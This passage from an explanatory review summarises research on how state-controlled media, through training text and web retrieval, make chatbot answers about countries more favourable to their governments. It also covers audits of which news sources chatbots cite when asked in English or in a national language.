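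All three sets of documents made answers more favourable than the base model's, and scripted news had the largest effect. Scripted news and other state-controlled news cover similar events from similar years in the same language, so the gap between them suggests that the scripts' content or wording makes answers more favourable than the general tone of Chinese news alone would.

The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training documents, and weaker in Korean. Answers to English prompts also changed, but less than answers in Chinese.

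The same articles would probably affect a commercial model less than they affected Llama 2 in the experiment. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese documents last, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for general readers in Good Authority, advises caution for this reason. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese beforehand that the 6,400 articles must have been a large part of its Chinese-language text about China. A commercial model has probably been trained on many millions of other Chinese pages.

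### The same question in Chinese and in English

If Chinese state text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models trained on it should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by changing only the language of the prompt.

They put 70 prompts about China and 191 about other subjects to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced it. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time for prompts about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for the others. The team registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

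A larger test used language models to judge answers to 828 prompts about six countries, such as whether a leader was a dictator or whether a country's courts could serve the people. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The researchers used a sample labelled by people to correct for possible bias in the automated judges, and the estimates barely changed.

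Few people would ask a chatbot anything as blunt as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, so the researchers also tested more natural questions. They took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites and translated the prompts and questions into English. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

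In a hand-checked sample of 98 WildChat prompts about Chinese politics, 46 were requests for ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 were requests for information or an opinion. All of these users wrote in Chinese and many presumably knew the country well, so an outsider might ask quite different questions.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the gap between languages, the gap should be large in other countries with a controlled press and small where the press is free. To test this, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Hungary, Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of one of their official languages. The 70% rule excludes Arabic and Spanish, because text in those languages comes from many countries with different media.

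The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 prompts per country, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with each country's average score for 2022 and 2023 on the World Press Freedom Index, which is compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable, relative to those in English, in countries with less press freedom. In the freest countries, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the national language.

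The pattern also appeared when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. It disappeared when they used prompts about the United States and China instead of the country itself, so the explanation cannot be that some languages produce warmer answers on every subject.

Some languages match their country less closely. Afrikaans represents South Africa, Urdu Pakistan and Hindi India, but the press in each country also works in other languages, and the freedom score covers all of it. The Hungarian answers date from early 2025, so favourable answers about the government refer to Orbán's.

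The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and its models were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the work with newer ones. Good Authority published the results for GPT-5.5, which show the same pattern in 38 countries, one more than the original 37. The extra country is almost certainly China. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, plots China as a reference point beside the original 37, using data from the separate comparison of Chinese and English.

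The repeat covered nine models and changed parts of the method. A panel of six language models judged the answers from seven of the nine, and a single judge handled the other two. Unlike in the paper, the researchers also dropped every prompt that a model refused to answer in either language. Dropping these prompts hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, refused 33.6%, and those were probably among the most sensitive.

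In *Model Audit*, which repeats the test with Chinese and English, all nine models described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons on China. Its English answers were already strongly favourable and used party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", so a small gap between languages doesn't show that a model's answers are balanced.

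*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases, though part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones, and the new scoring accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies have more chances to match.

### Causes, correlations and rival explanations

The six studies support different kinds of conclusion, and only the Llama experiment changed the training text.

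| Test | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search of CulturaX | Nothing | State text is common in a corpus that developers can use |
| Phrase completion | The type of phrase | Commercial models very probably trained on some state text |
| Further training of Llama 2 | The training documents | State text causes more favourable answers in that model |
| Chinese and English prompts, including real users' | The prompt language | The prompt language causes a difference, whose origin is open |
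| 37 countries | The prompt language | The language gap is correlated with press freedom |

One rival explanation is that language communities hold different opinions. If people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English, a model trained on both would reflect this even without state media. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, because ordinary Chinese pages also made answers more favourable. Waight and colleagues reply that scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary pages or other news on the same topics. The 37-country comparison also supports their view, since a general fondness for one's own country should also appear in answers in Norwegian or Danish.

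These replies don't fully separate opinion from state influence. The ordinary Chinese pages come from a censored internet, so they don't show what people would write if they could freely criticise the government. Waight and colleagues count the removal of critical text as part of media control, so they treat some of what a critic would call public opinion as an effect of that control. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, education and many other things that could influence what people write.

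Later training by the developer could also produce a gap. A company might train its model to give critical, balanced answers in English but put much less effort into Turkmen. This cannot explain the Llama results, because every version had the same later training. It could still explain gaps in commercial models, whose later training is secret. But it would account for the 37-country pattern only if companies mainly neglected the languages of countries with little press freedom. Turkmen and Tajik fit that description, but Icelandic and Estonian also have few speakers, and their countries have a free press.

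Waight and colleagues accept that developers could remove the gap by fine-tuning more or by translating every question behind the scenes. They argue that either fix would hide a symptom without removing the influence on the training text. If a company translated every question into English, for instance, users would get whatever slant the English answers have.

The judges compared the tone of the answers but did not check them against the facts. The 75.3% result could therefore mean that the Chinese answers were too favorable to the government, that the English ones were too harsh, or both.

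The researchers concede that each study's results, taken alone, could have other explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six. The evidence for the direction of the effect is good, but nobody outside the companies can say how large it is in a current chatbot, because that would require training the same model again without the state text. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though the researchers expect them to try.

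### Retrieving state media on disputed territories

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up a slant from the pages they retrieve. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attributed the difference to the sources and systems used for each language. Retrieval is easier to test than pretraining because researchers can change the documents and repeat the question without training a new model.

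Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B on BORDERLINES, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to. The same question can appear in several languages, as the one about Crimea does in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The models answered first without retrieval and then with the articles closest in meaning to each question, taken from WORLDSTATEMEDIA, the researchers' collection of state media articles.

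The researchers varied the retrieved documents in two ways. First, they took the articles from Wikipedia, from state media in English, or from state media in the claimants' own languages. Second, they either matched the articles to the prompt language, so that the question in Russian drew only on Russian outlets, or pooled the state media of all the claimants.

The three scores that summarise the answers are all based on $\mathrm{CS}(a,b)$, which is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't.

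The factuality score compares the answer to the English question, $c_{\text{en}}$, with an answer key from Wikipedia, $k$:

$$\text{Factuality}=\mathrm{CS}(k,c_{\text{en}})$$

The consistency score is the average agreement between the $n$ answers that a model gives about one territory in different languages:

$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{CS}(c_i,c_j)$$

If the Russian answer names Russia while the Ukrainian and English answers name Ukraine, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is 33.

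The third score measures geopolitical bias. It compares how often answers match the key in the language of the country that controls a territory (Con) and in the languages of the other claimants (Non):

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{Con}-\text{Non}}{\text{Non}}$$

If answers in the controlling countries' languages match the key 80% of the time and answers in the other claimants' languages match it 40% of the time, $\Delta$ is (80 − 40) / 40, or 100%. A $\Delta$ near zero means the prompt language has little effect on how often answers match the key.

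Retrieving from Wikipedia improved the factuality score in seven of eight combinations of model and retrieval method, and made little difference in the other. Retrieving from state media lowered the score in eight of 16 combinations, moving the English answer away from Wikipedia's, but raised it in two and made little difference in six.

Answers differed most between languages when models were given English-language state media matched to the prompt language. For example, a question in Arabic might come with English articles from an Arab country's state outlets. $\Delta$ rose above 100% for Llama and Command-R, so answers in the controlling country's language matched the key more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. Native-language articles had a weaker effect. Li and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't distinguish between. State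 media may push their governments' claims harder in English, where they address foreigners, or models may adopt a position more readily when they read it in English.

Pooling the claimants' media, rather than matching outlets to the prompt language, made answers more consistent and reduced $\Delta$ for every model and both kinds of state media. But it also produced the lowest factuality scores.

When a model gets Russian articles with the Russian question and Ukrainian articles with the Ukrainian one, its answers tend to differ. If the articles are pooled, it can draw on both countries' articles whichever language the question is in, so it is more likely to give the same answer each time. The consistency score is calculated without the answer key, so a model that named the same wrong country in every language would still get 100.

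Li and colleagues suggest that the competing arguments in the pool lead the model away from Wikipedia's answer. The pool's make-up may also contribute, because Ukrainian state outlets have far fewer English pages in the corpus than Russian ones. The articles closest to a question about Crimea could easily come mostly from one side. The scoring may matter too, since factuality is scored only on the English question. When outlets match the prompt language, that question presumably draws on media from English-speaking countries, which often have no claim to the territory. Pooling replaces those outlets with the claimants' own media.

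### Wikipedia as a yardstick

Wikipedia is a reasonable reference point for some of these disputes. Its articles have many authors who work under a shared neutrality policy, and they usually state both who administers a place and who else claims it. A government's news agency has an interest in leaving out rival claims.

A low score shows that an answer differs from Wikipedia's, not necessarily that it is false. "Belongs to" can refer to control on the ground or to legal title, and the answer for Crimea depends on which is meant. Li and colleagues note that Russian media emphasise control while Ukrainian media emphasise internationally recognised borders. A model forced to name one country cannot explain this distinction, which an outside reader would need to know about.

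The comparison also favours retrieval from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia articles should help a model reproduce an answer key taken from Wikipedia. Some of the gain in those seven combinations therefore comes from the test's design. The consistency and bias results are more useful for comparing ways of retrieving state media, because neither kind of state media supplied the key.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Li and colleagues leave tests of newer ones to later work. Current chatbots may be better at recognising a state outlet and presenting its claims as claims rather than facts. They also usually retrieve a mixture of sources, whereas the tested models received only Wikipedia or only state media.

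Territorial disputes are also an unusual subject because governments often repeat an official position on them, and a rival government publishes the opposite case. In a scandal at a Hungarian ministry, there is no second state to argue the other side. Pooling several countries' state media would not supply the missing view, which would have to come from the opposition, independent journalists or the courts.

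### What this means for a question in English

For a country with its own language and a tightly controlled press, such as Vietnam or Turkmenistan, asking in English probably avoids some of the favourable slant found in local-language answers. But the English answer may still be inaccurate, either because it is too harsh or because it rests on a handful of foreign reports.

Asking in English doesn't protect against the influence of state media that publish heavily in English, as they do in Kenya, Russia and China. The 37-country comparison does not cover Kenya, because many people elsewhere speak its official languages. If a search returns Russian or Chinese state pages in English, the answer may draw on articles written to persuade foreign readers. Li and colleagues' bias results don't measure this effect directly, because they come from questions in the claimants' languages. But the factuality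 results show that state media can also change the answer to an English question.

The choice of chatbot can matter as much as the choice of language. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. An outside reader could use a translation tool to ask a question in both languages, and a disagreement between the answers would be a useful warning. But DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably give a favourable picture of China's political system both times, so matching answers would not show that the picture was fair.

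## Which sources chatbots cite about a country

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents that a model received. Audits of live chatbots let the chatbot do its own search and record which sources it cites. When asked in English, chatbots tend to cite international institutions, news agencies, Wikipedia and English-language publications most, and they cite outlets that publish in the country's own language much less often. When asked in the national language, they cite more local journalism, although in Russian and Chinese they also seem to cite more state-controlled media.

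### The AI Information Map

The broadest of these audits is the AI Information Map, from the Media and Journalism Research Center. Its home page, *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems*, lists ten countries for the first phase. The center had planned to publish results for all ten between June and September 2026, but by the start of September it had published only those for Romania, Spain and Hungary. Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines, Serbia, South Africa and the United Kingdom are still to come. The three published countries are all in the European Union, which helps explain why EU institutions rank so high in the results. The map does not yet show which sources rank high for countries outside the EU, such as India.

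For each country, researchers asked ten systems 20 questions, each in English and in the national language. They used only the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, Grok, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Mistral's chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The questions cover the media, politics, the economy and public services, society and rights, and culture and local life. Some are broad, such as what the main political issues are, and others are written as if by someone with a practical problem, such as a voter living abroad.

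The researchers rephrased each question thousands of times and archived about 360,000 answers for Romania, 320,000 for Hungary and 400,000 for Spain. These totals make the results seem more reliable than they are. The Hungarian percentages come from a sample of 400 answers, equivalent to one for each combination of question, system and language, in which the Media and Journalism Research Center recorded 4,435 citations. The Spanish sample seems to be the same size, because each system's percentage of answers without links is a multiple of 2.5%, or one answer in 40. In the Romanian results, ChatGPT's six leading sources each have 7.1% of its citations, or one in 14, so that ranking may rest on only 14 citations.

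Comparisons between languages are more reliable because each includes all ten systems. But the map shows only which sources appear and in what role, not whether the answers were accurate or balanced.

### English questions and local newsrooms

Hungary has the clearest contrast. Newsrooms that publish in Hungarian, such as Telex, 24.hu and HVG, received 20.3% of citations when the question was in Hungarian and 3.7% when the same question was in English. The overall shares imply roughly 2,500 citations for questions in Hungarian and 1,900 for questions in English, so these newsrooms received about 500 citations in the first case and about 70 in the second. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

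The next table shows the four most-cited sources in each language, with their percentage of all citations. OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, and La Moncloa is the website of Spain's prime minister.

| Country | Question in English | Question in the national language |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | EU institutions 5.7, Reuters 5.5, Wikipedia 3.3, Daily News Hungary 2.8 | EU institutions 3.9, Telex 3.4, 24.hu 2.9, Reuters 2.3 |
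| Romania | OECD 5.3, Romania Insider 4.6, European Commission 4.5, Wikipedia 3.5 | Digi24 4.1, European Commission 3.5, Radio România Internațional 3.4, OECD 2.6 |
| Spain | El País 3.0, La Moncloa 2.7, Wikipedia 2.7, Reuters 2.5 | El País 6.2, Cadena SER 3.7, Wikipedia 3.0, La Moncloa 1.8 |

No single source dominates in any of the three countries. For each country, roughly three quarters of citations go to hundreds of sources outside the top dozen or so. The EU figure for Hungary combines many websites, while Telex is a single news outlet, so the ranking makes the EU look slightly more dominant than it is.

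The gap also appears in questions about politics alone. In English, Reuters and Wikipedia together supplied 18.7% of citations on Hungarian politics, and no Hungarian newsroom was among the top five sources. In Hungarian, Telex came first with 5.8% and 24.hu fourth with 5.0%. For Romanian politics, Wikipedia supplied 13.6% of citations in English and 8% in Romanian, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center.

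Spain shows the weakest version of this pattern, since El País leads in both languages. The Media and Journalism Research Center counts the newspaper's English and Spanish editions as one title, so some of the El País citations in the English answers may be to articles that people who don't know Spanish can read. After El País, the English answers relied on official sources. On the economy and public services, the Spanish government's La Moncloa site had 6.3% of English citations, more than any other source. A user who asks in English how well Spain's government is managing the economy may therefore get an answer based on the government's own account.

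Institutions are often good sources for facts such as budget figures or the text of a law, but they are less suitable for contested judgements in which they have a stake. The European Commission spent years in dispute with Orbán's government over the rule of law, so its reports on Hungarian courts provide expert evidence but also present one side's case. A reader who sees "European Commission" cited under an answer may recognise its expertise without knowing about the dispute.

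Asking in the national language brings up party and government websites as well as journalism. Tisza's website supplied 3.4% of the citations on politics for questions in Hungarian, and the website of the PSOE, Spain's governing Socialist party, supplied 4.7% for questions in Spanish. Hungary's statistical office and government portal also appeared about five times as often in Hungarian as in English.

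### Small outlets that write in English

When questions are asked in English, English-language titles about Hungary, such as Daily News Hungary, Hungary Today and The Budapest Times, gain some of the citations that Hungarian-language newsrooms lose. They received 7.5% of citations for English questions and 2.2% for Hungarian ones. If these titles count as local, local outlets received about 11% of citations in English and 22% in Hungarian, which narrows the gap from more than five to one to two to one. So asking in English reduces citations of the Hungarian-language press much more than citations of outlets in Hungary. But the English-language titles have far fewer reporters, and the map does not yet classify outlets by owner, so it cannot show whose interests they might serve.

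Romania Insider is an English-language site with a small editorial team and a little over 200,000 readers a month, yet it was the third most-cited source on Romania, after the European Commission and the OECD. It ranked ahead of every Romanian-language commercial newsroom. Seven of the ten systems cited it, and it supplied 9% of Claude's citations.

The outlet is probably prominent partly because it publishes in English and covers business heavily. Its share is highest, at 7.2%, for English questions on the economy and public services. Its articles also explain Romania to foreigners, so their wording is likely to be closer to an outside reader's question than the wording of a report in a Bucharest daily. The Media and Journalism Research Center considers the outlet serious and independent, but is concerned that one newsroom's choices about which stories to cover and how to tell them can replace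 the choices of many newsrooms.

Romania Insider also publishes daily and weekly reviews of the Romanian press, so some reporting by Romanian newsrooms reaches English answers under a citation that names only Romania Insider. Similarly, a citation to a Reuters story by a reporter in Budapest names only Reuters. Because citation counts include only the last publisher, they understate how much an answer relies on journalists in the country.

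### Warnings that come without evidence

A few of the questions asked which sources to trust or avoid. Outside readers have good reason to ask this, since they don't know the reputation of, say, Romania's television channels. In the Romanian answers, chatbots linked to supporting evidence for about 40% of their recommendations and 43% of their cautions. They did so for only 17% of their warnings that an outlet was associated with disinformation, the most serious charge in the study.

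The published shares are consistent with a total of only 63 flags, about 11 of which had a source. Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, and the Romanian site ActiveNews tied for first on the list, and the centre notes that the flagged names largely match those that independent researchers have linked to influence operations. However, the list also includes Digi24 and HotNews, mainstream newsrooms that the same chatbots often cite. When a flag has no link to a source, an outside reader cannot tell whether it is well founded.

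Hungary's figures are similar: chatbots gave evidence for 15.5% of 103 disinformation flags and 16.1% of 304 cautions. In Spain, about 53% of warnings had a link, and no chatbot called any Spanish outlet a source of disinformation. Results for individual chatbots vary so much between the two countries that they are hard to trust. Claude gave evidence for 3.3% of its judgements about Hungarian outlets and all of its judgements about Spanish ones. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0% and 93.6%. Small samples, changes to the products and differences in how researchers coded each country could all have contributed.

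Warnings can also be out of date. Hungary's public broadcaster drew the most cautions and the most disinformation flags, usually because of its ties to Orbán's government. The new government has since restructured it. Most of the answers date from before or just after the April election, but a chatbot trained on sixteen years of criticism could easily repeat it as if it were current. Almost none of the warnings concerned outlets critical of Orbán. This may reflect the state of Hungary's media, bias in the models or both, and the centre does not claim to know which.

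Chatbots sometimes cite outlets that they advise readers to treat with caution. Seven of the ten systems advised caution about Index.hu, a large Hungarian news site, mostly because of a change of owner, but it was still the tenth most-cited source in the study. Of its 50 appearances, 47 were in answers to questions in Hungarian, so an outside reader who uses a translation tool to ask in Hungarian is more likely to get an answer that relies on it than one who asks in English.

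### Concentration among a country's own outlets

The map gives each source's share but has no reference point for how large that share ought to be. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, use web traffic as one. They compare how chatbots distribute citations among a country's news outlets with how readers distribute their visits. Their measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which regulators use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. If $s_i$ is the percentage share of outlet $i$, then

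$$\mathrm{HHI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2$$

The HHI is 10,000 if one outlet has the whole market and close to zero if many small outlets share it. Suppose a country has four outlets with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of visits. The HHI for traffic is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If chatbots give the same four outlets 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of citations, the HHI for citations is 3,600 + 625 + 100 + 25 = 4,350. Citations are then 1.45 times as concentrated as traffic.

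Carragher and Carley made this comparison for five systems in 76 countries, using citation counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells data to website owners. The median ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini, and was 1.35 for ChatGPT. Depending on the system, citations were more concentrated than traffic in 67% to 86% of countries. Grouping outlets by owner lowered the ratios to between 1.11 and 1.79.

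Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few links and small outlets will often get none. But the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of the 76 countries. The systems' rankings of outlets also correlated more with each other (median 0.65) than with traffic (median 0.51). A second chatbot is therefore a less independent check on the first than a reader might expect.

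These results are compatible with the map's long lists of sources. The map includes everything a chatbot cites, such as encyclopaedias, ministries and foreign newspapers, while Carragher and Carley count only a country's own news outlets. An answer about Hungary can cite many different institutions and foreign media and still take its few Hungarian articles from the same few newsrooms.

### State-controlled outlets in the national language

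No system in the Ahrefs data clearly favoured state-controlled outlets over others, but those data come mainly from questions in English. To study other languages, Carragher and Carley used Search Arena, a collection of questions people asked search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 40% of the questions are not in English. They took their labels for state-controlled media from State Media Monitor, which is run by the same centre as the AI Information Map.

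When people asked in a country's national language, 16.7% of the chatbots' citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when people asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state outlets as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state outlets. The table shows results for six of the 16 countries and covers only questions in the national language.

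| Country | Citations to its own outlets | To state-controlled outlets | State-controlled share of citations (%) | State-controlled share of news traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 22.5 | 28.7 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 22.9 | 16.8 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Czechia | 55 | 11 | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Iran | 28 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Carragher and Carley report separate results for ten of the 16 countries. In the eight other than Russia and China, only 35 of 1,209 citations (about 3%) were to state-controlled outlets, so the 16.7% figure is a poor guide to a typical country. Vietnam's 2.6% looks low for a country with such a tightly controlled press, so many of its state-controlled outlets may not be labeled as such.

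Russian state outlets received a smaller share of chatbot citations than of traffic, as very popular sites tend to. They were still cited more than commercial outlets with similar traffic. Across all 16 countries, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of visits.

Another weakness of the comparison between languages is that the questions in Search Arena came from users, whereas in the AI Information Map researchers asked the same questions in both languages. Someone who writes in Russian may ask about different things from someone who writes in English about Russia. A question about a new pension rule in Moscow, for example, might well lead to a state news agency in any language. Carragher and Carley say that statistical claims from the Search Arena data are hard to defend, and they treat their results about AI as hypotheses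 to be tested later.

The direction fits the language gap that Waight and colleagues found in countries with less press freedom. They attribute that gap mainly to training text. If retrieval in Russian and Chinese also returns more state-controlled outlets, the two effects may add to each other.

### Foreign-government-funded media in answers about Iran

Iran's government controls the domestic press, while other governments pay for large Persian-language services aimed at Iranians. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* reports an audit of how chatbots handle these two kinds of news source. Gazzetta ran the audit on 14 August 2026 with Factnameh, a Persian fact-checking site. It replaced two reports that the researchers published in January and April and later withdrew.

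The first reports covered six models, which the researchers accessed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. They turned on web search with its default settings. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and xAI, the maker of Grok, OpenRouter uses the company's own search. For other companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, it uses Exa, an American search index, without telling the user. The researchers therefore mistook Exa's results for evidence of the sources that DeepSeek and Mistral use, and even speculated about Chinese search indexes. They also ran each prompt only once.

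For the new audit, the researchers reused the original 48 prompts, 36 in Persian and 12 in English. The prompts cover six topics, including the 2022 protests, the nuclear programme and compulsory hijab. Some are neutral, some use the state's or the opposition's vocabulary, and others ask whether a claim by either side is true.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 answered with their own companies' search. These five, plus DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, also answered with Exa. Each of the 48 prompts ran twice in each of the 12 set-ups, which gives 1,152 answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers without being shown which model had written them. An answer got 1 if it aligned with the Iranian state's narrative, 2 if it was balanced and 3 if it challenged that narrative. A refusal would have scored 0, but no model refused.

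| Measure | Own search | Shared index (Exa) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to foreign-government-funded media | 7–10% | 31–33% |
| Citations to Iranian state, semi-official and licensed media | Near 0% for GPT and Gemini, about 9% for Claude | Under 16% |
| Average score, lowest to highest model | 2.42–2.61 | 2.42–2.50 |
| Overlap in cited sites between two runs of a prompt | 13–31% | 78–88% |

With the shared index, almost a third of each model's citations went to media funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian, Radio Farda, Voice of America's Persian service, Deutsche Welle and Al Jazeera. BBC Persian had 686 citations, and Iran International came next with 247. Gazzetta does not list Iran International among its examples of this category, but later describes the channel as backed by a state budget. If the category excludes the channel, the true share is higher.

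This figure describes what Exa returns, so it applies to products that search with Exa. The 7% to 10% range is closer to what people get from chatbots that use their own search. Those chatbots also differed in the sources they cited. Two thirds of GPT's citations were to international bodies, campaign groups and academic work. Grok relied most on English Wikipedia, and Claude cited more Iranian exile media than the others. Kimi's search gave no addresses for the pages it used, so Gazzetta could not include it in these counts.

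A foreign government that funds an outlet does not necessarily dictate its reporting, and State Media Monitor grades these outlets differently. The funding still matters to an outside reader because several of these governments are in conflict with Iran's. If an answer cites BBC Persian, Radio Farda and Voice of America, two of its three sources depend on the same American agency.

### Whether the model searches, and how the question is worded

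With search turned on, Gemini searched for 21% of the Persian prompts (about 15 of 72 runs) and 54% of the English ones (about 13 of 24), and answered the rest from training alone. The English set is small and may contain a different mix of wordings, but the gap is wide. An Iranian who asks Gemini in Persian about a recent protest could get an older answer than a foreigner who asks in English.

Loaded wording had a large effect on every model. One prompt asked how Iran's enemies had exploited an event, while another asked why the same event had galvanised millions. With the companies' own search, answers scored higher when prompts used opposition vocabulary than when they used state vocabulary, by between 0.67 points for Claude and 1.08 for Kimi. With Exa, the gap reached 1.5 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, enough to move an answer from challenging the state's narrative to somewhere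 between balance and agreement. Gazzetta attributes the gap to state vocabulary retrieving pages that use it, which the models then follow.

Only 88 of the 1,152 answers aligned with the state's narrative, and 63 of those followed prompts worded in the state's favour. If all the prompts worded that way were in Persian, they produced 144 answers, of which about 44% aligned with the state. Questions about whether a claim was true led to more balanced answers. An outside reader may use loaded words without knowing it, for example by copying a phrase from a headline. Writing "riots" instead of "uprising" could affect which pages the search returns.

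The results also varied from one run to the next. Between 4% and 21% of prompts received a different score the second time, depending on the model and set-up. With the companies' own search, the two runs of a prompt shared at most 31% of their cited sites. This is a strong reason to be cautious about the AI Information Map's rankings for single chatbots, which seem to rest on one coded answer per question and language. For example, the map ranks the Russian agency TASS third among DeepSeek's sources on Hungary, with about six citations, but that ranking might be different if the questions were asked again a day later.

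Some citations would mislead even a careful reader. Exa returned pages from lranintl.com, a mirror site that Iran International runs to avoid censorship. It looked like a fake because its address begins with a lowercase L where the channel's main address has an I. Another site used Human Rights Watch's name but had no connection to the organisation. Gazzetta could not classify 7.3% of citations, many of which were to recently registered, anonymous Persian sites.

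The audit covers one day, and no human checked the scores. The judge was a Claude model, and some of the answers it scored came from another Claude model. With the shared index, though, it rated those answers about the same as the others. Most of the prompts were in Persian, so the results apply less to an outside reader who asks in English.

### Australia as a comparison

Chatbots can overlook a country's news sources even when language is not an obstacle. Australian newsrooms write in English and have a large presence online, yet about a fifth of the 434 news summaries that Timothy Koskie collected from Microsoft's Copilot linked to any Australian source. He collected them on computers in Sydney in 2024, for a study announced in the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study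 finds* (Birmingham, 2026) reported that more than half of the most-cited sites were American and that three of the seven prompts produced no Australian source.

This result is hard to compare with the Hungarian one. According to the University of Sydney's *Is AI making Australian news invisible?*, Koskie used prompts suggested by Copilot that had a global focus. One was for the day's top global news stories, for which foreign sources are a reasonable choice. Also, the figure of a fifth is the share of summaries with at least one Australian link, whereas Hungary's 20.3% is a share of all citations. The study shows that a chatbot may give a user in a wealthy English-speaking country little domestic journalism by default, but not whose reporting Copilot would use to explain Australian politics to a foreigner.

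Another test had a similar result. For *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for the day's news from simulated locations in 18 countries in February 2026, and counted the places mentioned in the 972 answers. The answers often mentioned the United States, wherever the request appeared to come from. The study didn't count sources, though, and news outlets in other countries also write about the United States.

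### How much a citation reveals

The audits' numbers differ so much partly because they divide by different totals. The AI Information Map calculates a newsroom's share of all sources cited. Carragher and Carley calculate shares among a country's own news outlets, and Gazzetta's shares depend on which search engine supplied the pages. A 20% share in one audit therefore can't be compared directly with 20% in another. The audits also tested different products. The map tested free consumer versions, while Gazzetta sent its prompts through companies' programming interfaces, where search can behave differently.

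The map is the most relevant evidence for the questions an outside reader is likely to ask, because it put the same questions about a country's affairs to chatbots in English and in the local language. English answers about Hungary mostly lacked Hungarian-language journalism of every kind, including the independent newsrooms that the chatbots recommended. Origo and Magyar Nemzet, a news site and a newspaper that the chatbots often described as pro-government, each had well under 1% of citations in Hungarian and English combined. This suggests that governments' own media are not the main problem in English answers about Hungary, even though the centre chose the country as its test of media capture.

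A citation also does not prove that the source influenced the answer. A chatbot may cite a page to disagree with it, as Claude often did with Iranian state documents, or attach a link to something it learned in training. It may also draw on pages it never cites, which Amani and colleagues found to be common. In the Hungarian sample, about a quarter of the sources were named without a link, so a reader could not easily check whether the outlet had published the report.

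Among the studies of live systems, Gazzetta's audit comes closest to measuring how retrieved pages influence answers, because five models answered the same prompts with two different search engines. The models' average scores were closer together with the shared index, which suggests that part of the difference between chatbots comes from their search engines. But the range of scores narrowed by only about a tenth of a point, the shared-index group includes two extra models, and Gazzetta gives no margin of error. The change in the effect of loaded wording was larger and appeared in almost every model, so it is better evidence that the retrieved pages influenced the answers.

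## Tests of factual accuracy by country and language

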